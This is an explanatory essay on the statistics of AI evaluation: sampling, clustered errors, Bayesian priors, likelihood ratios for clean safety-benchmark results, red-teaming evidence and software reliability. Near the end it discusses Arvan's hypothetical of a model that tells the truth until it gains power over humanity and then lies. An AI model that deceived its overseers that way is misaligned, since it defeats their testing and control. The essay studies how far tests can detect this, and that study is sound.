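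The condition is harder to satisfy for real samples. The paper describes a philosopher who visits the newly discovered planet Yog and examines 250,000 of its birds. To conclude that her sample has a 99% chance of being representative, she has to consider each representative sample as likely as each unrepresentative one. Her only apparent reason to do so is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. But she could also apply that principle to whether a demon is deliberately showing her an unrepresentative selection. If she gives the demon a probability of 50%, her sample has at most a 50% chance of being representative, and any probability above 1% brings that chance below 99%.

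Campbell and Franklin would dismiss the demon as a bare possibility, one of countless others that cancel each other out. Ignoring it is surely reasonable in practice, but the exchange suggests that this judgement comes from our beliefs about the world, since we can't learn which possibilities are negligible by counting samples.

Campbell and Franklin rely on such beliefs themselves when they discuss experiments. An agricultural researcher who compares two varieties of seed should randomise which plot each variety gets, because experience shows that soil fertility varies across a field. She needn't randomise for the colour of the seed packets, because nobody has reason to think it affects growth. A pollster should sample several suburbs, but a chemist who measures the specific gravity of a new substance needn't repeat the measurement all over the world.

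John Norton goes further in his material theory of induction, in which facts about the subject matter justify each inference. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* repeats his example of bismuth, whose melting point we can infer from one sample because bismuth is an element and most elements have a uniform melting point. If we believed that bismuth, like carbon, came in several forms with different melting points, one sample would not be enough. Biased sampling can defeat an inference on this theory too, but Norton has not required us to know that the sample is unbiased.

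AI evaluations are usually more like the polls than the bismuth, since evaluators know that results vary with the set-up and that somebody chose the requests. Campbell and Franklin discuss an example from another critic, Bipin Indurkhya, in which a person in a sealed room containing a million balls passes balls out through a slot, one at a time. After 3,000 turns, 95% of the balls have been black. Indurkhya says we shouldn't conclude that 95% of the balls in the room are black, since the person may be using the same two balls over and over. Campbell and Franklin agree, because the circumstances are suspicious. Someone who reads a pass rate but can't see how the testers picked or counted their cases has some of the same reasons for caution, even by the more permissive of the two standards.

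### When 1,000 cases count as fewer

Indurkhya's two balls also illustrate a problem that arises even without bias. A test with 1,000 scored cases can provide much less information than 1,000 independent cases would, because some of the cases nearly repeat others.

Test writers often ask several questions about one document or produce many variants of one template. Suppose a second tester also records 990 passes in 1,000, but her requests are ten variants of each of 100 templates, and all ten failures came from one template. If variants of a template always pass or fail together, she has in effect observed one failure in 100 cases. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate is then 0.03% to 5.4%, and its upper limit is about three times the 1.83% for 1,000 separate cases.

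The first premise of the Williams-Stove argument also becomes much weaker here. In the worst case, where half of all templates fail, only about 52% of samples of 100 templates come within 3.1 points of the true rate, compared with about 95% of samples of 1,000 separate requests. Most sets of 1,000 requests still match the population this closely, but most of them use far more than 100 templates. Her set uses only 100, and barely half of such sets may match.

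Usually variants are similar without being identical. If each group has *m* cases and the correlation between two results in the same group is *ρ*, then *n* cases are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 cases are worth about 270, and the margin of error nearly doubles.

Evan Miller of Anthropic brought this correction to the attention of people who evaluate language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). He recommends clustered standard errors, which are calculated by adding up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them. For the tester with 100 templates, the failed template deviates by −9.9 in total and each of the others by +0.1. Squaring these totals, adding them up, taking the square root and dividing by 1,000 gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, compared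 with 0.3 from the usual formula. If the ten failures had come from ten different templates, the clustered figure would also have been 0.3, so the correction increases the standard error only when results cluster. Miller found that on some popular evaluations the clustered standard error was more than three times the usual one. When it is three times as large, 1,000 questions give only as much precision as about 111 independent ones.

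Repeated runs of one prompt need similar care. Because answers to the same prompt can vary, testers may run each prompt several times and average the scores. If there are *n* prompts and *K* runs of each, the variance of the overall pass rate is

(*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

where *B* measures how much the prompts differ in their own chance of passing, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. More runs reduce only the second part. Imagine two assistants that both fail 1% of the time when a tester runs 100 prompts ten times each. The first has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt. For this assistant, *B* is zero and the 1,000 runs are as informative as 1,000 different prompts. The second always fails on one prompt in every hundred and never on the others. Here *W* is zero, and after the first run of each prompt the other 900 add nothing. The tester can get some idea of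 which assistant she has by checking whether failures recur on the same prompts.

Repeating the same prompts does help her learn how reliable the assistant is on those prompts. That may be what she wants to know if a company plans to send the same 100 prompts every night. If customers will write their own requests, she would usually do better to spend the same effort on new prompts.

The most common formula for a margin of error is also unreliable on small tests. It takes the observed pass rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, and it relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. After 50 passes in 50 cases, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives a failure rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty, whereas the exact method gives a two-sided interval that reaches 7.1%. Bowyer, Aitchison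 and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that the formula usually makes error bars on small benchmarks much too narrow, and they recommend other methods that are just as easy to use.

A large evaluation may contain only a small sample of a particular kind of request. In the original test, eight of the 200 tool requests failed, which gives an exact interval of 1.7% to 7.7% for the failure rate. If 20,000 of the 100,000 future requests require tools, that interval corresponds to about 350 to 1,550 failures. This range assumes that the 200 cases are independent, so it is too narrow if several of the eight failures came from the same faulty database connection.

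## Updating on test results with Bayes' theorem

The tester who saw all 50 requests pass became about 47% confident that she had one of the company's good builds. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one step. The odds of a good build started at 1 to 9, and 50 passes are 7.9 times as likely with a good build as with a bad one, so the odds became 7.9 to 9.

In general,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

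The prior odds are what someone believed before the test, and the posterior odds are what she should believe after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. This tester had only two failure rates to consider. Usually the rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the prior has to be a curve over that range.

### From a prior to a posterior failure rate

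Statisticians often take this curve from the beta family. A beta prior for the failure rate *q* has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its height at *q* is proportional to

*q*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *q*)^(*b* − 1)

If the cases are independent once *q* is fixed, the probability of *k* failures in *n* cases is proportional to *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, which adds the exponents and produces another beta curve, with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*. The mean of this posterior is

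(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

In effect, *a* and *b* are counts of failures and passes that the evaluator adds to her own.

Setting both parameters to 1 gives a flat prior, under which every failure rate is equally likely. The assistant in the running example failed 10 of 1,000 requests, so with this prior the posterior mean is 11/1,002, or 1.1%, and there is a 95% probability that the failure rate lies between about 0.55% and 1.83%.

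Now suppose the evaluator has a prior equivalent to 2,000 earlier cases with a 5% failure rate, so that *a* is 100 and *b* is 1,900. After the same test, the posterior mean is 110/3,000, or 3.7%. The prior has twice the weight of the test, so the estimate lies two thirds of the way from the observed 1% to the earlier 5%. She would expect about 3,700 failures in 100,000 requests, compared with 1,100 under the flat prior.

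Even priors meant to express ignorance can disagree when failures are rare. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative to the flat one, sets *a* and *b* to one half. After 10 failures in 1,000, it gives a mean of 1.05%, close to the flat prior's 1.10%. After no failures in 1,000, it gives 0.05%, half the flat prior's 0.10%, and the test results can't show which estimate is better.

An evaluator can also update separately for each prompt if she runs it several times. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) does this to estimate the pass rate of a model's worst prompt. Running each prompt only once isn't enough, because a single failure would make the estimate zero. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, the method gave a 90% probability that the model passed less than 2% of the time on at least one prompt. An attacker who resubmitted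 such a prompt would get a harmful answer almost every time, whatever the model's average pass rate.

### Borrowing an earlier model's record

The prior equivalent to 2,000 cases might come from the assistant's previous version, which failed 100 of 2,000 requests. Adding those counts to the new ones treats the two versions' cases as exchangeable, which is reasonable if only something like the colour of the buttons has changed but much harder to defend if the company has retrained the model.

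The test result can show that it was a mistake to borrow the prior from the earlier version. Under this prior, the chance of ten or fewer failures in 1,000 was far below one in a million. An evaluator who gets such a result has good reason to think that the new version is different, and she shouldn't report 3.7% as though the prior still applied.

It is better to base the prior on how much failure rates have varied between versions. Suppose the company's earlier releases had an average failure rate of 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The beta prior with that mean and spread carries the weight of only about 118 cases, however many requests each release answered, and gives a posterior mean of 1.4%. By testing one old version more thoroughly, the evaluator would learn more about that version but very little about how far the next one might depart from it.

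A company with a single earlier version can't measure this spread, but it can use the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed for medical studies. This method gives the old data a fractional weight by raising their likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. At a weight of one half, the 2,000 old requests count as 1,000, and the posterior mean for the assistant is 60/2,000, or 3%. At a weight of one tenth, they count as 200, and the posterior mean is 20/1,200, or 1.7%.

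*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) gives a formula for how much weight an old record should get. When the old record differs from the new situation, the formula limits how many cases the record can count as, and the limit depends on how much the two differ. If the new version really fails 1% of the time and the old one failed 5%, the old record counts as at most about 12 cases, even if it contains millions. If the new rate is 4%, the limit is about 410. To apply the formula, however, the evaluator would need to know the new rate, which is what she is trying to estimate.

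Some analysts also put a prior on the weight given to the old data and update it with the data. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that this procedure can discard the old data completely but can never fully pool it with the new data.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, tested borrowing on eight simulated models, each a set of 30 biased coins representing 30 questions. They then tried to rank slightly altered versions of the models, using up to 16 trials per question from the originals as a prior. A few old trials improved the ranking when new trials were scarce. A heavier prior helped at first but hurt the ranking as new results came in. Real updates can change a model's behaviour more than these small random adjustments did, so the simulation probably makes borrowing look safer than it is.

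Standards for safety-critical software can be stricter. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that testing supports a reliability claim only if engineers test the same version of the software. That rule avoids false confidence, but it discards everything the company has learned from earlier versions.

### What a result is worth whatever the prior

People with different priors can still agree on the likelihood ratio. For example, if the assistant fails either 1% or 1.5% of the time, ten failures in 1,000 tests are about 2.6 times as probable at the lower rate. Each person therefore multiplies their odds in favor of the lower rate by about 2.6. Someone who began with even odds becomes 72% confident in the lower rate, while someone who began at 10% becomes 22% confident.

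The ratio always compares two particular hypotheses, and it can vary enormously depending on which two are chosen. The same ten failures favour a failure rate of 1% over one of 5% by a factor of about 55 billion. The hypothesis that the failure rate is above 1% covers a whole range of rates. To find how probable the result is under that hypothesis, an evaluator has to say how likely each rate in the range is, which brings part of the prior back in.

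Kaur uses likelihood ratios to measure how much a clean result, one with no failures, can show. The main example is AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 0.1% or half that, 0.05%. According to Kaur, safety reports most often claim a reduction of this size. A model passes all 520 prompts 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower rate, so the likelihood ratio of higher to lower is 0.77. If the two rates were equally probable before the test, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. Exactly one failure would give a ratio of 1.54 and raise that probability from 50% to about 61%.

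The next table shows the same calculation for other pairs of rates. A ratio below 1 favours the lower rate in each pair, and a ratio above 1 favours the higher.

| Failure rates compared | Ratio after 520 passes | Ratio after one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

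When failures are fairly common, seeing none in 520 prompts is surprising and therefore informative. If failures are very rare under both hypotheses, a clean result is likely either way and barely changes the odds, but a single failure nearly doubles the odds in favor of the higher rate.

Kaur calculates where the two results carry equal weight. Let *p* be the higher rate and *rp* the lower one. For small rates, the logarithm of the ratio after *n* passes is about −*np*(1 − *r*). One failure adds ln(1/*r*) to that. The two have the same size when

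*p* = ln(1/*r*) / (2*n*(1 − *r*))

Suppose a system is tested on 520 prompts to judge whether its failure rate is p or half of p. When p is 0.133%, a test with no failures favors the lower rate as strongly as a test with exactly one failure favors the higher rate. When p is above 0.133%, the result with no failures is the stronger evidence, and when p is below it, the result with one failure is.

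The formula is correct but easy to misread. When the higher rate is about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, one failure in 520 favours neither rate. Above that, as Kaur notes, one failure also favours the lower rate, because more failures would be expected at the higher one. At 1% against 0.5%, for example, a clean result and one failure both favour 0.5%, and the clean result is only somewhat stronger evidence. The two results favour different rates, with the clean one as the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between 0.133% and 0.27%.

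The same expression gives the length of clean run needed to halve the odds on the higher rate: 138 prompts when that rate is 1%, 1,386 when it is 0.1%, and nearly 139,000 when it is 0.001%. If an evaluation is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds on a higher rate below about 0.0014%.

Halving the odds may not be enough. Kaur bases the required ratio on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, a clean result has to reduce the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at 1%, but about 92,000 at 0.01%.

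### Tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

Red teams deliberately try to make a model misbehave, adapting their attacks as they go instead of using a fixed list of prompts. Kaur extends the calculation to red teaming by replacing the model's failure rate with the probability that the whole procedure succeeds. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list without a failure to provide the same evidence.

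If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, a failed campaign favours safety by a factor of only 1.5. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure shows nothing at all. People who advertise attacks usually report how often they succeed, but the difference between the two success rates is what makes a failed attack informative. (Kaur's paper says in one caption that two such procedures differ by two orders of magnitude in the evidence they provide. Its own figures give a factor of about five per campaign, on a logarithmic scale.)

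To measure these rates, the red team has to run its procedure on models it already knows to be safe or unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous capability but almost never report how often their procedures detect it. The success rate against safe models is harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that those models are safe.

All these calculations assume the trials are roughly independent. A red teamer who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Prompts in a benchmark can also repeat each other. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 274 independent prompts, and the ratio of 0.77 rises to about 0.87. Kaur describes this correction as a first approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result more likely at a given failure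 rate, which makes that result weaker evidence.

Kaur's employer, a security company, may have a commercial interest in how people value different kinds of testing. This matters little for the formulas, which anyone can check with a calculator, but more for the claims about what laboratories do and don't report, which rest on a preliminary review of public documents.

### A prior that allows for a perfect system

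A flat prior spreads probability continuously over all possible failure rates, so any single exact rate, including zero, has probability zero. No number of passes can raise that probability. An evaluator who thinks the assistant might never fail therefore needs a prior that gives a failure rate of exactly zero some positive probability.

Suppose she puts 10% on "never fails" and spreads the other 90% evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%. Then 1,000 requests pass. A perfect assistant was certain to produce this result. On the evenly spread part, its probability was only 1/1,001. The probability that the assistant never fails is now

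0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,001) ≈ 99.1%

A lump of just 1% would have risen to 91%.

The 1,000 passes nearly prove perfection here because of how the evaluator distributed the other 90% of her prior. She spread it evenly over all failure rates, so nonzero rates below 0.1% received a total probability of only 0.09%. A system that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass the same test 90% of the time, but her prior gave such systems very little weight compared with the 10% lump. The next table shows what happens to the same lump when she confines the rest of the prior to lower rates.

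| Range of the other 90% | Probability of "never fails" after 1,000 passes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 99.1% |
| 0 to 1% | 53% |
| 0 to 0.1% | 15% |

An evaluator who puts a lump of prior probability on a failure rate of exactly zero has to think carefully about very low failure rates, because they are the main alternative to zero and the test can hardly distinguish them from it. But a single genuine failure eliminates the lump.

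Engineers sometimes have grounds for assigning some prior probability to a system having no safety faults. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest checking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar verification turned out to have no safety faults after extensive use. This could work for a simple emergency braking system. They point out that nobody can yet prove the design of machine-learning software correct, so it is hard to see what would justify such a prior for a language model. They rule out perfection for a vehicle as a whole, since a tyre can fail however good the software is.

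### Taking the worst prior

Zhao and colleagues think that most assessors can't justify a complete prior curve. An assessor might have good reasons to be 90% confident that a failure rate is below a target, but no reasons to choose a precise shape for the curve on either side. If she picks a convenient shape, she adds assumptions she doesn't hold. In conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, she states only the few beliefs she can defend. The method then finds the least favourable conclusion across every prior that fits them.

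Suppose an assessor has confidence *θ* that the rate of serious failures is at most *ε*, and wants to claim that it is at most some larger value, *p*. She observes *n* cases without a serious failure. The worst prior puts all of *θ* at exactly *ε*, because among the acceptable rates this one makes a clean result least probable. It puts the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *p*, where an unacceptable rate makes a clean result most probable. Her odds on the claim are then at least

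*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × ((1 − *ε*)/(1 − *p*))^*n*

This is Bayes' theorem again, with the least helpful likelihood ratio that her beliefs allow.

For the assistant, let *ε* be one serious failure in 10,000 requests and *p* one in 1,000. To become 95% confident in the claim, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the target needs 830 clean cases. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 3,270, and one who starts at 10% needs 5,710. The rule of three requires about 3,000 in each case. The conservative method can therefore require less testing than the rule of three, but only if the assessor already has strong evidence that the system is good.

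Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. According to a well-known RAND Corporation study, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Under the conservative method, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than humans needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. However far the car drives, the assessor cannot claim that it is more than 100 times safer, because none of her stated beliefs concern rates that low.

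Failures greatly increase the amount of testing this method requires. In another example, the car has caused 43 deaths, and the assessor wants to show that its fatality rate is at least 20% lower than that of human drivers. The RAND approach requires about 5 billion miles, and the conservative method about 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

The method can also take account of evidence from earlier versions. Suppose an old version of the car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the company has just updated it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and she can make the 95% claim without further testing. If she is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. This is partly because she has a strong belief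 about how safe the old version is, but only a belief about how the new one compares with it.

A longer clean record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. At first, the record is evidence that both versions are safe. But as it grows, it increasingly favours a possibility the assessor never ruled out, that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is not. Zhao and colleagues call this "too good to be true".

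Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply similar reasoning to a car that has driven through winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 80% confident in advance that the failure rate meets its target in each season. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving helps less and less. They criticise the common practice of either counting old evidence in full or discarding it. Their calculation supports giving it partial weight, though much closer to none than to full.

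A prior that is conservative for one quantity may not be conservative for another. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound on the failure rate is not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other produces results that are too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) works out the worst case separately for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

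Missing detail in the data can also make an assessment too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, even a cautious assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A pass rate creates the same risk if it counts clumsy refusals and deleted files as the same kind of failure.

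Using the worst prior also doesn't protect an assessor who wrongly assumes that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allowed for possible correlation between results and found that a growing run of passes eventually lowers an assessor's confidence in the system unless she had enough confidence before testing began. In some scenarios, a run without failures even supports the system less than a run with a few. One way to understand this is that she would also see an unbroken run of passes if each test largely repeated the one before.

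*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to language models. It replaces the single beta prior with a set of beta priors and reports the resulting range of posteriors. The method assumes that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. According to the paper, it does not suit agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools, so it might cover the assistant's routine requests but not the ones that required tools.

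## Predicting untested cases from tested ones

An evaluator can use Bayes' theorem to turn test results into probabilities for the assistant's failure rate. But she will never observe that rate, only further requests that pass or fail, and she could try to predict those directly. In the 1930s the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if she considers the requests exchangeable, her predictions will match those of someone who believes in a fixed but unknown rate.

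### De Finetti's theorem

The theorem requires the order of the requests to be irrelevant to her however many of them she considers. There is then exactly one prior over pass rates, *F*, that reproduces all her probabilities. For any particular sequence of *n* requests with *k* passes, her probability is

∫ *θ*^*k* (1 − *θ*)^(*n* − *k*) d*F*(*θ*)

If she knew that each request passed independently at a rate *θ*, the sequence would have probability *θ*^*k* (1 − *θ*)^(*n* − *k*). The integral averages this probability over all possible rates, weighting each by *F*.

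De Finetti didn't believe in objective chances, and he used the theorem to explain what people mean when they call a chance unknown. If the evaluator judges the 1,000 tested requests to be exchangeable with the 100,000 to come, the theorem lets her treat them all as draws at one unknown rate. She still has to choose *F* and defend her judgement that the requests are exchangeable.

The theorem can fail when the number of cases is finite. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and one black ball, and someone draws both. The two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of fixed rates gives these probabilities, because any mixture would give some probability to drawing two white balls or two black ones. The closed suite with exactly 9,800 passes was a larger example, where a good sample lowered the tester's expectations for the remaining items.

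### Laplace's rule of succession

The best-known choice of *F* is the flat prior, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the eighteenth century. We can work out its predictions without calculus by marking random points on a line from 0 to 1. The first point is the pass rate. Each request then gets its own point, and the request passes if that point falls below the first.

After *n* requests there are *n* + 1 points on the line, with *n* + 2 gaps between and around them. The next request is equally likely to land in any gap. If *k* requests have passed, *k* points lie below the pass rate, so *k* + 1 of the gaps do too. The probability that the next request passes is therefore

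(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After 990 passes in 1,000, this is 991/1,002, or 98.9%.

The same line gives the chance of a long run without failures. All *n* requests pass only if the pass rate is the highest of the *n* + 1 points, which has probability 1/(*n* + 1). For *n* + *N* requests, the probability is 1/(*n* + *N* + 1). Dividing this by the first gives the chance that the next *N* requests all pass, given that *n* already have:

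(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *N* + 1)

Suppose none of the assistant's ten failures in the 1,000 test cases was serious. The table gives the chance that a further run will also have no serious failures, under the flat prior and the Jeffreys prior.

| Further requests | Chance of no serious failure, flat prior | Chance of no serious failure, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.90% | 99.95% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% |
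| 1,000 | 50% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% |

The two priors give nearly the same probability for the next request, but over the whole period of use, the probability under one is ten times that under the other. Under the flat prior, the evaluator would need about 1.9 million clean requests to be 95% confident that the next 100,000 will be clean. Giving some prior probability to a failure rate of exactly zero would make her more optimistic.

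Two priors that are both meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) treat this as a reason to doubt the Bayesian approach. Their alternative needs no prior. After an unbroken run of successes, its estimate for the next case mostly falls between the estimates from those two priors.

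They also recount Laplace's own example. He assumed that history began 5,000 years earlier, counted 1,826,213 sunrises since then, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. By the same rule, the sun has only about an even chance of rising every day for the next 5,000 years. Laplace said the odds would be incomparably greater for anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. His rule applies when someone knows only a process's record, so an evaluator who knows how the assistant works may have good reason to depart from it.

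### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement in civil aviation was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This was a reasonable requirement. According to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

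Littlewood and Strigini asked how much someone could learn from failure-free testing. They assumed that failures occur at a constant unknown rate and that the observer starts from a kind of complete ignorance. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Laplace's result for a run without failures also applies when the run is measured in hours instead of requests. A system that has worked for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of working for another 1,000. To have an even chance of it working for another billion hours, engineers would first have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

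Strong prior beliefs could shorten the test, but someone has to justify them. If an observer wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours but will test for only 1,000 hours, she more or less has to believe that before the test starts.

Engineers often try to justify such beliefs by citing a development method that has worked before. Littlewood and Strigini also apply Laplace's rule to a method's track record. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the probability that it succeeds again is 11/12, or 92%. That is far too low for a system that must almost never fail. They suspect that even this figure is optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

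They didn't deny that extremely reliable software exists. American telephone switches had reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But they concluded that nobody could establish such reliability before a complex system had been in use for a very long time, even by combining tests, proofs and the developer's record. They recommended designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines already took this approach by ruling out any assumption that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands.

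Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still stood by this message in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but other doubts then became more important, such as whether the software that scores the tests is correct. They also complained that people had credited them with fixed numerical limits, when what can be shown depends on the system and the evidence available. They said they would now give more weight to evidence that a system has no faults at all.

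Their argument applies fairly directly to the assistant. A company can run many copies at once, so it can accumulate testing time far faster than an aircraft accumulates flight hours. But it also replaces its builds far more often, and a new build starts with little failure-free running of its own.

### How to weight the possibilities

Whether a person learns anything from a sample depends on how she spread her probability over the possibilities beforehand. A fair-minded person therefore need not learn in roughly the way Laplace's rule describes, even though the rule can look like common sense.

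Suppose an AI system will pass or fail each of three requests, which gives eight possible patterns of results. One natural way to be impartial is to give each pattern a probability of 1/8. Another is to give each possible total of passes (0, 1, 2 or 3) a probability of 1/4, then split that equally among the patterns that produce the total.

| Passes in all | Number of patterns | Weight per pattern if patterns are equal | Weight per pattern if totals are equal |
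|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose the first two requests pass. The only patterns still possible are pass-pass-pass and pass-pass-fail. If all patterns had equal weight, the third request has a 1/2 chance of passing, the same as before the test. If all totals had equal weight, its chance is 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), or 3/4, which is Laplace's answer.

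Someone who gives equal weight to every pattern of 101,000 results will still expect the next request to pass with probability 1/2 after 1,000 passes, or even after 100,000. By de Finetti's theorem, this is the special case in which *F* puts all its weight on a pass rate of exactly 50%. The person is therefore certain that each request is like the toss of a fair coin, which is a very strong belief even though giving every pattern equal weight looks open-minded.

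Carnap considered this weighting and rejected it because it makes learning from experience impossible. The one he preferred in 1950 gives equal weight to the totals. Two years later, in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods*, he presented a whole family of rules. For cases with two possible results, the probability that the next one passes is

(*k* + *λ*/2) / (*n* + *λ*)

The larger *λ* is, the less the data change the person's prediction. At 2 the formula is Laplace's rule, and as *λ* grows without limit it approaches the rule that ignores the data. After the assistant's 990 passes in 1,000, a *λ* of 100 gives 94.5% and a *λ* of 1,000 gives 74.5%. Values below 2 give the data more weight than Laplace's rule does. The Jeffreys prior corresponds to 1, while 0 gives the "straight rule", which predicts the observed rate, here 99%. After a single pass, the straight rule makes the next pass certain,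 which is hard to accept.

The 1/2 in Carnap's formula assumes that passing and failing were equally probable before the test. If *γ* is the initial probability of a pass instead, the formula becomes

(*k* + *λγ*) / (*n* + *λ*)

and it covers every beta prior. The evaluator who relied on 2,000 earlier cases with a 95% pass rate had a *λ* of 2,000 and a *γ* of 0.95. The formula even works for the closed suite of 10,000 items if we set *λ* to −10,000 and *γ* to 0.98, although Carnap allowed no negative values. It then gives 97.9% for an item that the tester hasn't rerun, as subtraction did.

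Carnap found that predictions are more accurate with small values of *λ* in a uniform world and with larger values in a disorderly one. An evaluator who doesn't yet know how uniform the assistant's behaviour is can't use this to pick a value, though she may know something about similar systems that would help.

### Counting the behaviours that fit a clean record

Some arguments about AI depend on the same choice of weights. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post, describes their general form. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In a safety argument, the Xs might be harmful goals and the Ys harmless ones.

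The philosopher Marcus Arvan published an argument of this kind in *AI & Society* in 2024, drawing on Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction. He gives a short version in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. A language model could face an unlimited number of situations, and testers can observe only a tiny part of them. Arvan compares a model that tells humans the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies. Every observation before that date fits both. The date has now passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. Because infinitely many misaligned functions fit any set of test results, Arvan concludes that testing can never reliably show that a model is aligned. He draws the same conclusion about research on a model's inner workings, and recommends that we control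 AI as we control people, through policing, deterrence and social practices.

Arvan is right that no finite record logically rules out a later change. A theorem of probability also supports him. If two hypotheses both imply the evidence, observing it doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. Martin and colleagues, following Karl Popper, illustrate this with an observer who looks for swans only in Raleigh. Under one hypothesis all swans are white, and under the other they are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. However many white swans she sees there, she gains no new reason to favour one hypothesis over the other.

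But the number of hypotheses that fit the evidence doesn't determine their combined probability. Infinitely many hypotheses can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1. Some must be less probable than others, and the probabilities can fall quickly enough for learning to be possible.

Under the flat prior of Laplace's rule, the probability that the first failure comes at request *t* is 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Each of the infinitely many hypotheses of the form "the system behaves well until request *t*" gets some weight. A clean run of 1,000 requests eliminates those with *t* up to 1,000. The others keep their relative weights, as the theorem requires, but the chance that the next request is the first failure falls from 1/2 to 1/1,002.

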